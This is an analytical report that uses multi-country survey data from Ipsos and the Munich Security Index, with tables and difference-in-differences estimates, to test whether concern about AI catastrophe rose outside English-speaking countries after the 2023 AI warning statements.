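# Did concern about AI catastrophe rise outside the English-speaking world after the 2023 warning statements?

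## The 2023 warnings and the surveys taken before and after them

In the spring of 2023, two public statements warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe. An open letter in March asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. A one-sentence statement on 30 May warned of the risk of human extinction. Both were in English, and most of their best-known signers worked in the United States, Britain or Canada.

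Most people in the world don't speak English at home, so the warnings may never have reached many of them, or may have reached them only as a headline. Several polling organizations began asking the same questions about AI in many countries before 2023 and continued afterwards. Their data provide some evidence about whether worry rose outside the English-speaking countries. Any rise is harder to explain, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which reached people everywhere, only months before the warnings.

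### The open letter and the extinction statement

The open letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023). *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check. The signers also made longer-term requests, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters and liability for harm done by AI.

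The letter's case rests on four questions. Should we let machines flood the media with propaganda? Should we automate away every job? Should we build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should we risk losing control of civilization? Catastrophe is one worry among several, and the word "extinction" does not appear. Readers frightened by the letter may have been worried about jobs or fake news rather than catastrophe.

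Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organizations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Other signers saw the text only when the institute asked them to sign. Someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and some people added false signatures. Fortune counted more than 1,100 signers by 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count on the institute's page eventually reached 31,810. The institute offers translations into French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but it posted the Arabic one in August 2023, months after the letter had left the news. People who read only Japanese, Hindi or Spanish depended on journalists or on someone else's translation.

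The extinction statement is much shorter and blunter than the March letter. The 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't call for a pause, a law or any other specific measure. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names among the signers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta had signed. The center confirmed signers by email or personal contact, so false names were less of a problem than they had been with the March letter.

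According to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023), more than 370 people, including three Chinese researchers, had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement by 31 May. The Center now displays 50 names, some listed with posts they took up later. Of these 50 people, 41 have posts in the United States, Britain or Canada. Five of the other nine work in China, and one each in Russia, Taiwan, France and Austria.

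The center's press release also cites an American poll as evidence of "growing public sentiment" about AI's dangers. Some of the public was already worried before the scientists spoke, so a rise in worry between 2022 and 2023 may not have begun with their warning.

### Three kinds of worry, three trackers

Polls about AI measure at least three things that press reports tend to conflate: belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, the rating of AI as a serious risk to one's country, and general unease about AI products. People can hold one without the others. A voter may rank AI high among national risks because of disinformation, without having considered whether AI could escape human control. Someone who dislikes dealing with a bank's chatbot may have no opinion about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

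The main source on belief in catastrophe is a yearly survey of predictions by Ipsos, a market research company based in France. Each autumn Ipsos asks people how likely each event on a list is in the coming year. One event is a rogue AI program "that can't be shut down" causing "significant havoc" (from here on, the rogue-AI question). For *Global Advisor 2024 Predictions* (2023), Ipsos interviewed 25,292 adults in 34 countries between 20 October and 3 November 2023. The previous survey wave was in autumn 2022.

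Havoc is much less severe than extinction, and the question covers only one year, so a person convinced that AI will destroy humanity in 2060 should answer "unlikely". The Ipsos report is also inconsistent about where the havoc would happen, which is "in my country" in one chart and "globally" in another. The World Economic Forum (2023), summarizing the 2022 wave, described problems "around the world", so the global wording is more likely to be correct.

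Some surveys have asked about catastrophe more directly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard book talk how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The question offered seven probability ranges and set no time frame. They also asked whether the audience agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, as the pollster YouGov had asked 1,001 American voters in July 2023. Both samples are American, so they cannot show whether concern changed elsewhere.

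Two multi-country polls from late 2023 cannot show whether concern rose, because neither has an earlier figure for comparison. Ipsos' *Attack of the Drones* (2023) includes a question, asked in 30 countries, about an AI-based defense system breaking free of human control and threatening humanity. Ipsos added the question that year. The UK government published a single-round survey of about 1,100 adults in each of nine countries, conducted from 9 to 13 October 2023. Measuring change requires a tracker, a survey that repeats the same question in the same countries at intervals.

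The *Munich Security Index* tracks how people see risks to their country. The Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on foreign policy and defense, produces it with the consultancy Kekst CNC. The index surveys about 1,000 people per country and covers more than 30 risks, including "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence". Respondents answer five questions about each risk, covering the overall risk, the damage it could do, whether it is growing, how soon it might strike and how prepared the country is. The five answers count equally toward a score from 0 to 100, so the AI risk score can change because people feel less prepared, even if they think the danger is no greater.

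The Ipsos AI Monitor, a separate survey in about 30 countries, measures general unease about AI. Ipsos asks people whether products and services using AI make them nervous (the nervousness question).

### What happened when

Fieldwork, when survey answers are collected, often happens well before the year in a report's title, which can easily mislead readers. The World Economic Forum's March 2023 article quoted the columnist Kevin Roose on how scary he found GPT-4, then said many people seemed to share his reservations, citing Ipsos' predictions for 2023. Ipsos had collected those answers in the autumn of 2022, before the public could use GPT-4 or ChatGPT.

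The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2022* (2022) uses interviews from November 2021, which followed a first wave in February and March of that year. Interviews for the conference's *Munich Security Index 2023* (2023) ended everywhere but Ukraine on 7 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The conference's *Munich Security Index 2024* (2024) is the first edition with answers from after the warnings. Interviews for the conference's *Munich Security Index 2025* (2025) took place in November 2024, and those for Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) took place in November 2025.

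| Date | Event | Tracker fieldwork |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | | Munich index; Ipsos nervousness question |
| Autumn 2022 | | Ipsos rogue-AI question |
| 19 October–7 November 2022 | | Munich index |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | |
| 22–29 March 2023 | Open letter: date on the text, then wide news coverage | |
| 31 March–28 April 2023 | Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT | |
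| 26 May–9 June 2023 | | Ipsos nervousness question |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | |
| 20 October–3 November 2023 | | Ipsos rogue-AI question |
| 24 October–16 November 2023 | | Munich index |
| 1–2 November 2023 | UK AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park | |
| Spring 2024, spring 2025 | | Ipsos nervousness question |
| 14–29 November 2024 | | Munich index |
| 5–25 November 2025 | | Munich index |

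ChatGPT, GPT-4, the open letter, the Italian block and the extinction statement all came between autumn 2022 and autumn 2023. Neither the rogue-AI question nor the Munich index has a wave between those two autumns, so a rise from one to the next can't be traced to any one of the five events. ChatGPT's use also kept growing after its release in November 2022. The service reached 100 million users in two months, according to Ipsos' *Gen AI goes mainstream*, and visits to the site peaked in May 2023, the month of the extinction statement.

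The 2023 wave of the nervousness question opened four days before the extinction statement and closed ten days after it, so some people answered before the news and some after. The previous wave was in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The UK summit, where governments discussed the dangers of the most advanced AI, overlapped with the last three days of the Ipsos predictions survey and fell in the middle of the Munich fieldwork. It cannot have affected the Ipsos answers much, but it may have had some effect on the Munich ones.

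### Country groups and difference-in-differences

If the warnings traveled mainly in English, they should have had more effect where people read and watch the news in English. Testing this requires sorting countries by language. The Anglophone countries are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. A second group, the English-official countries, includes India, Singapore, South Africa and the Philippines, where English is an official language but most people grew up speaking something else. Many of their newspapers and universities use English, so grouping them with either Britain or Brazil would blur the comparison. All other countries form the third group.

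The groups are unequal in size. Ipsos has rogue-AI figures for both 2022 and 2023 in 31 countries. Four are Anglophone (New Zealand has no 2022 figure and Ireland was not surveyed), three others have English as an official language, and 24 are in neither group. The Munich index covers eleven countries in both years, excluding Ukraine. Three are Anglophone, two others have English as an official language (India and South Africa), and the remaining six are France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Brazil and China.

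Difference-in-differences compares such groups over time by subtracting the change in one from the change in the other. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the share of people who think an AI disaster likely rises from 20% in 2022 to 32% in 2023 in the Anglophone countries, and from 30% to 37% in the non-English group. The rises are 12 and 7 points, so the difference-in-differences is 5 points. The subtraction removes the starting levels, so it doesn't matter that the non-English group was more worried at the start. It also removes the effect of anything that pushed both groups up by the same amount, as ChatGPT might have done.

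Those 5 points measure the effect of English-language warnings only if concern would otherwise have risen equally in both groups. That is a strong assumption, because ChatGPT may have caught on faster in some places than in others. The method also can't detect an effect that the groups share. If the extinction statement had frightened Canadians and Brazilians equally, the method would have shown an effect of zero.

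The same subtraction works between questions. The Ipsos predictions survey also asks how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth, which the 2023 warnings did not address. If "likely" answers rose as much for asteroids as for rogue AI, people had probably just become readier to call any disaster likely. A question used this way is called a comparison question.

### How large a change has to be

Every wave draws a new sample, so percentages shift a little even if nobody changes their mind. For two separate samples, the standard error of the change is

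SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares giving an answer in each wave and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people interviewed. By the usual convention a change stands clear of sampling noise if it exceeds about twice the standard error (1.96 times, to be exact). With shares near 30% and 500 people in each wave, the standard error is √(0.21/500 + 0.21/500), or 2.9 points, so a change must exceed about 6 points. With 1,000 in each wave the threshold is about 4. Mexico, South Africa and South Korea had about 500 respondents in the 2023 predictions survey, half as many as the year before, which puts their threshold near 5.

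These thresholds are somewhat low because the formula assumes simple random samples, while Ipsos mostly uses online panels and weights the answers. Ipsos gives the precision of a single figure as plus or minus 3.5 points for 1,000 people and 5 points for 500. Using those margins to compare two waves raises the thresholds to about 5 and 7 points. With 31 countries, one or two should also cross a 95% threshold by chance alone.

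A difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one country with the change in another, is noisier still because it uses four samples. With 1,000 people in every wave and shares near 30%, it must exceed roughly 6 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. Averaging over four countries with samples of that size lowers the threshold for a change from 4 points to 2. The formula does not apply directly to the AI risk score, which is an average on a scale and not a share of people. The Munich Security Conference reports a margin of error of 3.1% for its samples of about 1,000.

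Ipsos cautions that its samples in 15 countries, including China, Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico, are more urban, more educated or richer than the population. Such people are also more likely to read English and to have tried ChatGPT, so the survey may pick up reactions to a foreign warning that most people in those countries never heard. This bias should be fairly stable from one wave to the next, which makes changes between waves more reliable than the levels themselves. India is the exception because its 2022 survey was online, while about 1,800 of its 2,200 respondents in 2023 answered face to face. A shift in the Indian figures may reflect the new method as much as any change of opinion.

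## Four explanations and what each predicts

If people in Brazil or Japan were more worried about AI in late 2023 than a year earlier, the warnings are only one possible reason. Worry may have spread from English-language news, which is the diffusion explanation. ChatGPT may have startled people everywhere at once. Each country may have reacted to its own AI industry, politics and economic prospects. Or belief in catastrophe may not have risen, and the surveys may have picked up general unease or a change in how people answer.

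Two of these explanations have defenders who rely on the trackers. Ipsos attributes the shift in its own data to ChatGPT. David Wyld, a management scholar at Southeastern Louisiana University, attributes national differences in the Munich index to local conditions. Neither was writing specifically about catastrophe. Anyone arguing for diffusion, or for no real rise, has to start from general research on news and surveys.

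### Diffusion from English-language news

The case for diffusion begins with agenda-setting, the theory that people consider an issue more important when the news media cover it more. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most. Their answers closely matched the issues the news media had emphasized. Editors also cover what their readers already care about, so the match can't show whether the coverage or the concern came first. But hundreds of later studies have built on the idea.

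The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is very good at telling them what to think about. On this view, weeks of headlines about extinction should push AI up people's list of serious risks, which is close to what the Munich index measures. But the headlines may not convince people that a rogue AI will probably cause havoc next year. A reader in Seoul could see five articles about the extinction statement and decide that the scientists were exaggerating. Agenda-setting also works through repetition, so one day of headlines about a one-sentence statement shouldn't do much.

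Korean editors must pick up a warning published in California before it can reach that reader. Lei Guo and Chris Vargo studied how news media influence one another across borders, using 4,708 online news sources from 67 countries in 2015. Wealthier countries attracted most of the attention and were more likely to shape how other countries saw the world, according to the abstract in the GDELT Project's *Global Intermedia Agenda Setting*. But the flow of news was less centered on the United States than earlier research had found. In a second analysis of 2015 coverage, Guo and Vargo found that large economies and populous countries set the agenda for reporting on international politics, and that trade between countries also helped explain the flow. Their 67 countries include all eleven in the Munich index. A warning about technology may travel differently from political news, and neither result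 is specific to English-speaking countries, since Germany and Japan are also rich.

The argument for English comes from research on who speaks which languages. In *Links that speak*, Ronen, Gonçalves and colleagues (2014) mapped the connections between languages using 2.2 million book translations, the edits of 2.5 million Wikipedia editors and nearly 550 million tweets. On Wikipedia and Twitter, two languages counted as connected if people who wrote in one were significantly more likely to also write in the other. English was the central hub of all three networks, surrounded by a handful of smaller hubs that included Spanish, German, French, Russian, Portuguese and Chinese. An idea can pass from Spanish to English through anyone who speaks both languages, but it may need two or three such intermediaries to get from Vietnamese to Mapudungun, which is spoken in Chile.

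Ronen and colleagues argue that a language's place in the network affects how quickly its speakers receive international information. They tested whether better-connected languages produce more internationally famous people, and found that they do, but they didn't measure how quickly information arrives. Their data also end in early 2012 and cover people who tweet, translate books or edit Wikipedia, a small and educated part of any population. How local television covered the warnings probably mattered more for the general public.

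Information also spreads more easily from English into other languages than in the opposite direction. *Leveraging Dynamic Heterogeneous Networks to Study Transnational Issue Publics*, a study of European debate about COVID-19 on Twitter, cites earlier research showing that online communities in different languages connect more often through English websites than directly. International audiences rarely notice content in languages other than English, so an equally alarming letter in Japanese would probably have received little attention outside Japan.

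If the diffusion explanation is right, worry should rise after March 2023, especially where people follow English-language news or read English well. Within a country such as Brazil, it should rise more among people who read English than among those who don't. It might also rise more in countries where people speak one of the smaller hub languages than in countries whose languages have few connections.

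Diffusion also implies that worry should rise earlier where English is common, but the trackers can't test this because a news agency can translate a story within hours and the surveys are a year or more apart. More seriously, if fast translation meant that the extinction statement led the evening news in Jakarta and Warsaw as well as London, knowing English would have made little difference, and a difference-in-differences comparison would miss the effect.

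### ChatGPT as a worldwide shock

Ipsos, the company behind the nervousness question, says in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) that "the earthquake that was the introduction of ChatGPT" moved attitudes suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 waves, and that they have shifted little since. This explanation is appealing because people could see what AI did without a journalist or a translator. People in Turkey or Thailand could type a question in their own language and read the answer, and some of them would have started to wonder what such machines might do next without ever hearing of the open letter.

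The survey dates allow other explanations, because the open letter and the first days of the extinction statement also fell between the start of one wave and the end of the next. Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness about AI products, and a chatbot can make people nervous about their jobs without making them fear a catastrophe.

A Swiss survey has the same difficulty. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. Acceptance of AI fell in four of seven decision-making scenarios, and people wanted more human oversight. Most Swiss people speak German, French or Italian at home, so the result is consistent with a shock that did not depend on English. But the second round came about two months after the extinction statement. The paper reports that the boom in generative AI "is associated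 with" the fall, but the fall is also associated with the warnings, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

If ChatGPT's release was a worldwide shock, concern should have risen in nearly every country, whatever its language, starting between December 2022 and mid-March 2023, before the open letter. The rise should be larger where more people had used or heard of ChatGPT. China is a useful test because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there. An equally large rise in China would be some evidence against the view that using ChatGPT changed people's minds, although Chinese people could still read about it and try Chinese rivals.

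The shock explanation has to assume that ChatGPT made people more afraid of AI. A useful new product won't necessarily frighten people, and Ipsos finds that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost equally common, often in the same people. ChatGPT could have made people think harder about AI and left them divided.

The effect of ChatGPT is also hard to separate from the effect of news about it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites an analysis of newspaper headlines before and after ChatGPT's launch, which found that coverage of AI grew and became more negative, and that regional media drove the increase in an index of AI anxiety. Agenda-setting by the press could therefore have raised worry even without the warning statements. The open letter was also partly a reaction to the new models. The two explanations differ on whether the warnings added any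 worry beyond what ChatGPT and its press coverage would have caused.

Comparing people by their knowledge of English doesn't cleanly separate these explanations either. ChatGPT worked better in English than in many other languages in early 2023, so people who knew English had more reason to be impressed by it, and they were also more likely to have read the warnings.

### Local conditions

Wyld (2025), in *AI Alarm Bells*, compared the AI risk scores in the first four editions of the Munich index. Scores rose throughout the G7, a group of rich democracies, while those in Brazil, India, China and South Africa moved in different directions. He attributes the contrast to "cultural, socio-economic, and political factors". If he is right, the question of whether "the rest of the world" became more worried has no single answer.

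Wyld's explanations for individual countries are weak. India's score fell sharply between the first two editions and then stayed low. Wyld suggests that Indians grew familiar with AI and came to accept it as government and industry promoted digital projects. He then suggests that the decline may reflect skepticism toward technology, but skepticism would probably increase worry. He has no measure of familiarity, policy or investment to compare with the scores, and with enough local factors to choose from, any pattern can be explained afterwards. The 2023 statements play no part in his account.

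Surveys can test one version of this explanation, which is based on economic expectations. In November 2024 the Munich Security Conference found that majorities in China and India expected their countries to be richer and more secure in ten years. Among the G7 publics, only Americans expected the same. People who expect their country to rise may see AI as a way to speed that up, while people who expect decline may see it as another threat. Ipsos makes a related argument in its 2026 summary, which says that looking at AI only as technology, and ignoring economics, geopolitics and society, misses "the pre-existing attitudes driving the new attitudes". Both this and the ChatGPT explanation could be true, since ChatGPT could explain why opinion moved in 2023 and national outlook could explain which way it moved.

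Some of the national differences are older than ChatGPT. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, published in 2021. People in developed countries mostly expressed worry and futuristic expectations, while people in developing countries were more enthusiastic. The survey included France and South Korea, as well as India and Nigeria, where English is an official language, so the pattern matches wealth more closely than use of English.

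Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Great Britain as countries that are more nervous and less excited about AI. This is a gap in 2026 levels, so it can't show that the English-language warnings opened it in 2023. Pessimism about the economy could produce the same grouping, since Americans were also the most likely of all the publics surveyed to expect AI to make their economy worse.

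Local conditions should make concern change at different times and in different directions from country to country. For example, Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in April 2023 might have made Italians more worried than the French. Countries where AI is bringing investment and jobs might become less worried while others become more worried. A fall in concern is the clearest sign of a domestic cause, because frightening news or a frightening product can't easily explain it.

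Slow-moving conditions can't explain a sudden jump in concern by themselves. If Germans were as pessimistic about their economy in 2022 as in 2023, that pessimism alone doesn't explain why their view of AI changed in between. The jump would require either a change in economic outlook or another trigger.

### No real rise in fear of catastrophe

The figure on the rogue-AI question could have risen without more people expecting a catastrophe. People may have become uneasy about AI in general, because of job losses or fake videos, and that unease may have affected their answers to any question that mentions AI. Or they may have become more willing to call every kind of disaster likely.

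*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) warns that survey results depend heavily on how pollsters word a question, whom they ask and when. What people think about AI also differs from how they feel about it, and neither translates directly into what they do. The review found mixed evidence on how overall sentiment was changing over time, and a lack of high-quality tracking studies. It concentrates on North America and Europe, and describes the Global South as "starkly underrepresented" in existing surveys. It doesn't claim that the apparent rise in concern about catastrophe is an illusion, but it shows how easily such an illusion could arise, particularly in countries with little other polling to check it against.

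The worries people report about AI are also mostly less dramatic than extinction. According to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), public concern centers on losing jobs, privacy and control. "Losing control" could refer to a machine that nobody can switch off, but it may also cover everyday worries, since the review's examples of unwelcome autonomous or intrusive devices include smart locks. The review also cites a survey in which 12% feared catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI. That share could double without most people changing their minds.

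Answers about different risks move together. Interfax-Ukraine reports that in the Munich interviews of November 2025, people in most countries rated most risks as less serious than a year before, though in Britain, the United States and India more risks rose than fell. A drop in worry about AI that year might therefore have had nothing to do with AI. Similarly, the war between Israel and Hamas could have raised worry about AI in autumn 2023, when both the Ipsos and the Munich interviews took place within weeks of its outbreak.

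If people became gloomier in general, the comparison questions should show more fear of other disasters too. Asteroids are a better comparison than nuclear weapons, because a war could give people good reason to fear nuclear weapons more but shouldn't change their view of asteroids. If people became more uneasy about AI in general, asteroid answers should stay flat while nervousness about AI products rises along with the rogue-AI figure. Subtracting the asteroid answers from that figure would not remove the effect of this unease.

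Both versions also predict that few people will name AI when an interviewer asks an open question about what worries them. When asked for the biggest problem facing their country, most people mention prices or crime, and even someone who puts the chance of an AI disaster at one in ten might do so. Few mentions of AI would therefore be only weak evidence that nothing changed, while a jump in unprompted mentions of runaway AI would be strong evidence of a change.

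### Telling the explanations apart

More than one explanation can be true at once. For a question such as the rogue-AI one, the change in country *i* is roughly a sum:

Δᵢ = S + D × Eᵢ + Lᵢ + Rᵢ

S is the effect that every country shares. Eᵢ is how far English-language news and English skills reach in country i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the extra effect of the warnings where Eᵢ = 1. Lᵢ is the effect of local conditions, and Rᵢ is any change in how people answer questions about disasters in general.

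The invented rises were 12 points in the Anglophone countries and 7 in the non-English group. If "likely" answers about asteroids rose by 2 points in both, subtracting those 2 points as an estimate of Rᵢ leaves rises of 10 and 5. The 5 points common to both groups could come from ChatGPT or from warnings that reached everyone in translation, since S includes both. The 5-point gap could come from English-language news, or from anything else that sets the Anglophone countries apart, such as gloom about the economy, which belongs in Lᵢ.

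Adding countries helps less than it seems to, for a reason that dates from the 1880s. The anthropologist Edward Tylor had compared marriage customs in 350 societies and concluded that societies develop through regular stages. The statistician Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have borrowed their customs from each other or inherited them from a common ancestor, in which case they were not 350 separate pieces of evidence. Countries that share a language and a news market have the same problem. If *n* countries fall into groups of *m*, and the changes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent cases is about

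n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 24 non-English-speaking countries fall into groups of four with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they are equivalent to 24/2.5, or fewer than 10, independent countries. Borrowing between countries, which Galton treated as a nuisance, is one of the things to detect here. A worldwide shock and quick, thorough borrowing both predict a rise in all 24 countries, so that result would not distinguish between them.

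The last column of the table shows which explanations lead to the same prediction. If that prediction comes true, we still can't tell which explanation is correct.

| What to look for | Diffusion | Worldwide shock | Local conditions | No real rise | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue-AI answers, autumn 2022 to autumn 2023 | Rise in most countries | Rise in nearly all countries | Rise in some, fall in others | Rise possible, but without more belief in catastrophe | Diffusion and shock |
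| Start of the rise | After the open letter of March 2023 | Before the open letter | Around domestic events | No particular date | None |
| Link with English | Larger rise where English reaches further; no link if translation was fast and thorough | None, unless English speakers used ChatGPT more | None after allowing for wealth and economic outlook | None | Shock, local conditions and no real rise; also diffusion if translation was fast |
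| Link with use of ChatGPT | None after allowing for exposure to the warnings | Larger rise where more people used it | Varies by country | Possible, if use made people uneasy about AI in general | Shock and general unease |
| Link with economic expectations | None | None | Larger rise where people expect decline | Possible, if gloom affects all answers | Diffusion and shock; local conditions and general gloom |
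| Asteroid answers | Flat | Flat | Flat | Rise as much as rogue-AI answers if people became gloomier; flat if only unease about AI grew | Everything except general gloom |
| People who name AI catastrophe unprompted | More | More | More in some countries | Few, with no increase | Diffusion and shock |

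## Belief in an AI that cannot be shut down, country by country

Ipsos' question about rogue AI is the closest measure of belief in an AI catastrophe that pollsters repeat in many countries. The average share of people who thought a rogue-AI event likely in the coming year rose from 27% in autumn 2022 to 35% in autumn 2023. The share rose in most non-English-speaking countries. It is less clear whether it rose more in English-speaking countries, because that depends on which earlier wave one starts from and what one subtracts.

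### The question and its four waves

The published series on rogue AI begins with Ipsos' *Global Advisor 2022 Predictions* (2021) and runs for four autumns.

| Fieldwork | Adults | Countries | Rogue AI likely | Asteroid impact likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October–5 November 2021 | 22,023 | 33 | 27% | 16% |
| 21 October–4 November 2022 | 24,471 | 34 | 27% | 22% |
| 20 October–3 November 2023 | 25,292 | 34 | 35% | 22% |
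| 25 October–8 November 2024 | 23,721 | 33 | 35% | 21% |

Rogue AI was not a leading worry in the early survey waves. In 2021, 38% of respondents expected foreign hackers to cause a global IT shutdown, and Ipsos' *Do Americans really expect 2022 to be a better year?* noted that fewer expected trouble from a rogue AI.

The 2023 and 2024 reports are both inconsistent about whether the havoc would happen at home or globally, while the 2021 report has "globally" throughout. If Ipsos changed the question between 2022 and 2023, the effect is hard to guess. Some people would find havoc somewhere in the world more likely than havoc at home, while others would take "globally" to mean the whole world at once and find that less likely. The change would have applied in every country, so it matters more for the size of the average rise than for comparisons between countries.

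The 8-point rise is also slightly overstated because the list of countries changed. The Philippines, where 52% answered "likely", and Portugal, where 37% did, have figures for 2023 but not for 2022. In the 31 countries with figures for both years, the average rose 7 points, from 27.5% to 34.5%. Ipsos counts every country equally, so Hungary affects the average as much as India does.

Between 2021 and 2023 the average share answering "likely" rose by 8 points, while the share answering "unlikely" fell by only 4, from 50% to 46%. The share giving neither answer fell from 23% to 19%. Some of the rise may therefore reflect people forming an opinion for the first time rather than switching from "unlikely", as one would expect in the year when AI became widely discussed.

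### The rise from 2022 to 2023

Ipsos published each country's 2023 figure and its change since 2022. The 2022 figures below are the 2023 figures minus that change, so they may be off by a point because of rounding. The last column is the change in rogue-AI answers minus the change in asteroid answers.

| Country | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Change 2022–23 | Asteroid change 2022–23 | Difference |
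|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anglophone** | | | | | | | |
| Canada | 18 | 17 | 33 | 27 | +16 | +5 | +11 |
| United States | 22 | 25 | 35 | 34 | +10 | −2 | +12 |
| Great Britain | 20 | 21 | 31 | 27 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Australia | 26 | 29 | 31 | 31 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| **English-official** | | | | | | | |
| Singapore | 36 | 34 | 43 | 36 | +9 | +2 | +7 |
| South Africa | 33 | 36 | 42 | 40 | +6 | −2 | +8 |
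| India | 46 | 53 | 52 | 53 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| **Other** | | | | | | | |
| China | 25 | 36 | 48 | 32 | +12 | +6 | +6 |
| Belgium | 24 | 20 | 31 | 35 | +11 | +3 | +8 |
| Brazil | 30 | 28 | 39 | 39 | +11 | +1 | +10 |
| Romania | 24 | 15 | 26 | 29 | +11 | +3 | +8 |
| Switzerland | 29 | 22 | 33 | 32 | +11 | +1 | +10 |
| France | 25 | 25 | 35 | 35 | +10 | −3 | +13 |
| Mexico | 31 | 25 | 35 | 38 | +10 | +3 | +7 |
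| Netherlands | 18 | 19 | 29 | 28 | +10 | −3 | +13 |
| Spain | 31 | 22 | 32 | 30 | +10 | +2 | +8 |
| Chile | 28 | 23 | 32 | 33 | +9 | −1 | +10 |
| South Korea | 33 | 29 | 38 | 35 | +9 | +1 | +8 |
| Turkey | 43 | 34 | 43 | 49 | +9 | +4 | +5 |
| Argentina | 27 | 16 | 23 | 25 | +7 | −2 | +9 |
| Hungary | 15 | 12 | 19 | 17 | +7 | +3 | +4 |
| Italy | 25 | 22 | 29 | 35 | +7 | +2 | +5 |
| Poland | 26 | 16 | 22 | 20 | +6 | +1 | +5 |
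| Japan | 21 | 18 | 23 | 21 | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Malaysia | 53 | 53 | 58 | 64 | +5 | +7 | −2 |
| Indonesia | n/a | 47 | 51 | 54 | +4 | −4 | +8 |
| Sweden | 16 | 24 | 27 | 25 | +3 | −1 | +4 |
| Colombia | 31 | 29 | 30 | 32 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| Peru | 27 | 29 | 30 | 37 | +1 | −3 | +4 |
| Germany | 26 | 32 | 31 | 34 | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Thailand | n/a | 42 | 40 | 44 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Concern rose in 22 of the 24 countries in the "other" group, by 6.9 points on average. In 12 of them it rose by 9 points or more, which is more than sampling error would explain, even with samples of 500 and Ipsos' own wider margins. The falls in Germany and Thailand are small enough that they could be sampling error. Belgium, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland each rose by 10 or 11 points, about as much as the United States and Britain.

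The average rise is well above its standard error even after a large allowance for Galton's objection that countries may copy one another and so are not independent cases. The changes in this group have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. If the group counts as only about ten independent cases, the standard error of the average is 4.1/√10, or 1.3 points, and the average rise is five times that.

Belief in an AI that cannot be shut down was already more common outside the Anglophone countries. In 2023, a majority held this belief only in Malaysia, the Philippines, India and Indonesia. Among the Anglophone countries, the share ranged from 27% in New Zealand to 35% in the United States.

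### Did the Anglophone countries rise more?

The four Anglophone countries rose by 9.5 points on average, from 23.0% to 32.5%. The difference-in-differences is therefore

9.5 − 6.9 = 2.6 points.

The sign is the one that diffusion through English-language news would predict. Sampling error alone could produce a gap of a little over 2 points, or nearly 3 with Ipsos' margins. The larger problem is that countries with the same language moved so differently. Canada rose by 16 points and Australia by 2. Allowing for that spread, the standard error of the gap is

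√(5.7²/4 + 4.1²/24) = 3.0 points,

which is more than the gap itself. The 5.7 is the standard deviation among the Anglophone countries.

A comparison with random groups of countries also shows that the result is weak. Of all the possible groups of four among the 28 countries, whatever their language, about 15% had an average rise of at least 9.5 points. The result also depends heavily on single countries. Without Canada the gap shrinks to 0.4 points, and without Australia it doubles to 5.1.

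Some of the gap may come from starting levels, if concern grows more easily where it is low. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand began above 40% and changed little, while the Anglophone countries began between 17% and 29%. The 14 countries in the "other" group that also began in that range rose by 7.7 points, which narrows the gap to 1.8 points.

The countries where English is an official language don't fit the diffusion explanation well. Belief there rose by an average of 4.7 points, less than in countries where English has no official role (the "other" group). India lowers the average, but its change of −1 point may mean little because of the switch to face-to-face interviews. Without India, the average rise in Singapore and South Africa was 7.5 points, close to that of the "other" group. Three countries are too few to support a firm conclusion, but their results don't suggest that an English-language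 press made concern grow faster.

### Asteroids and other disasters

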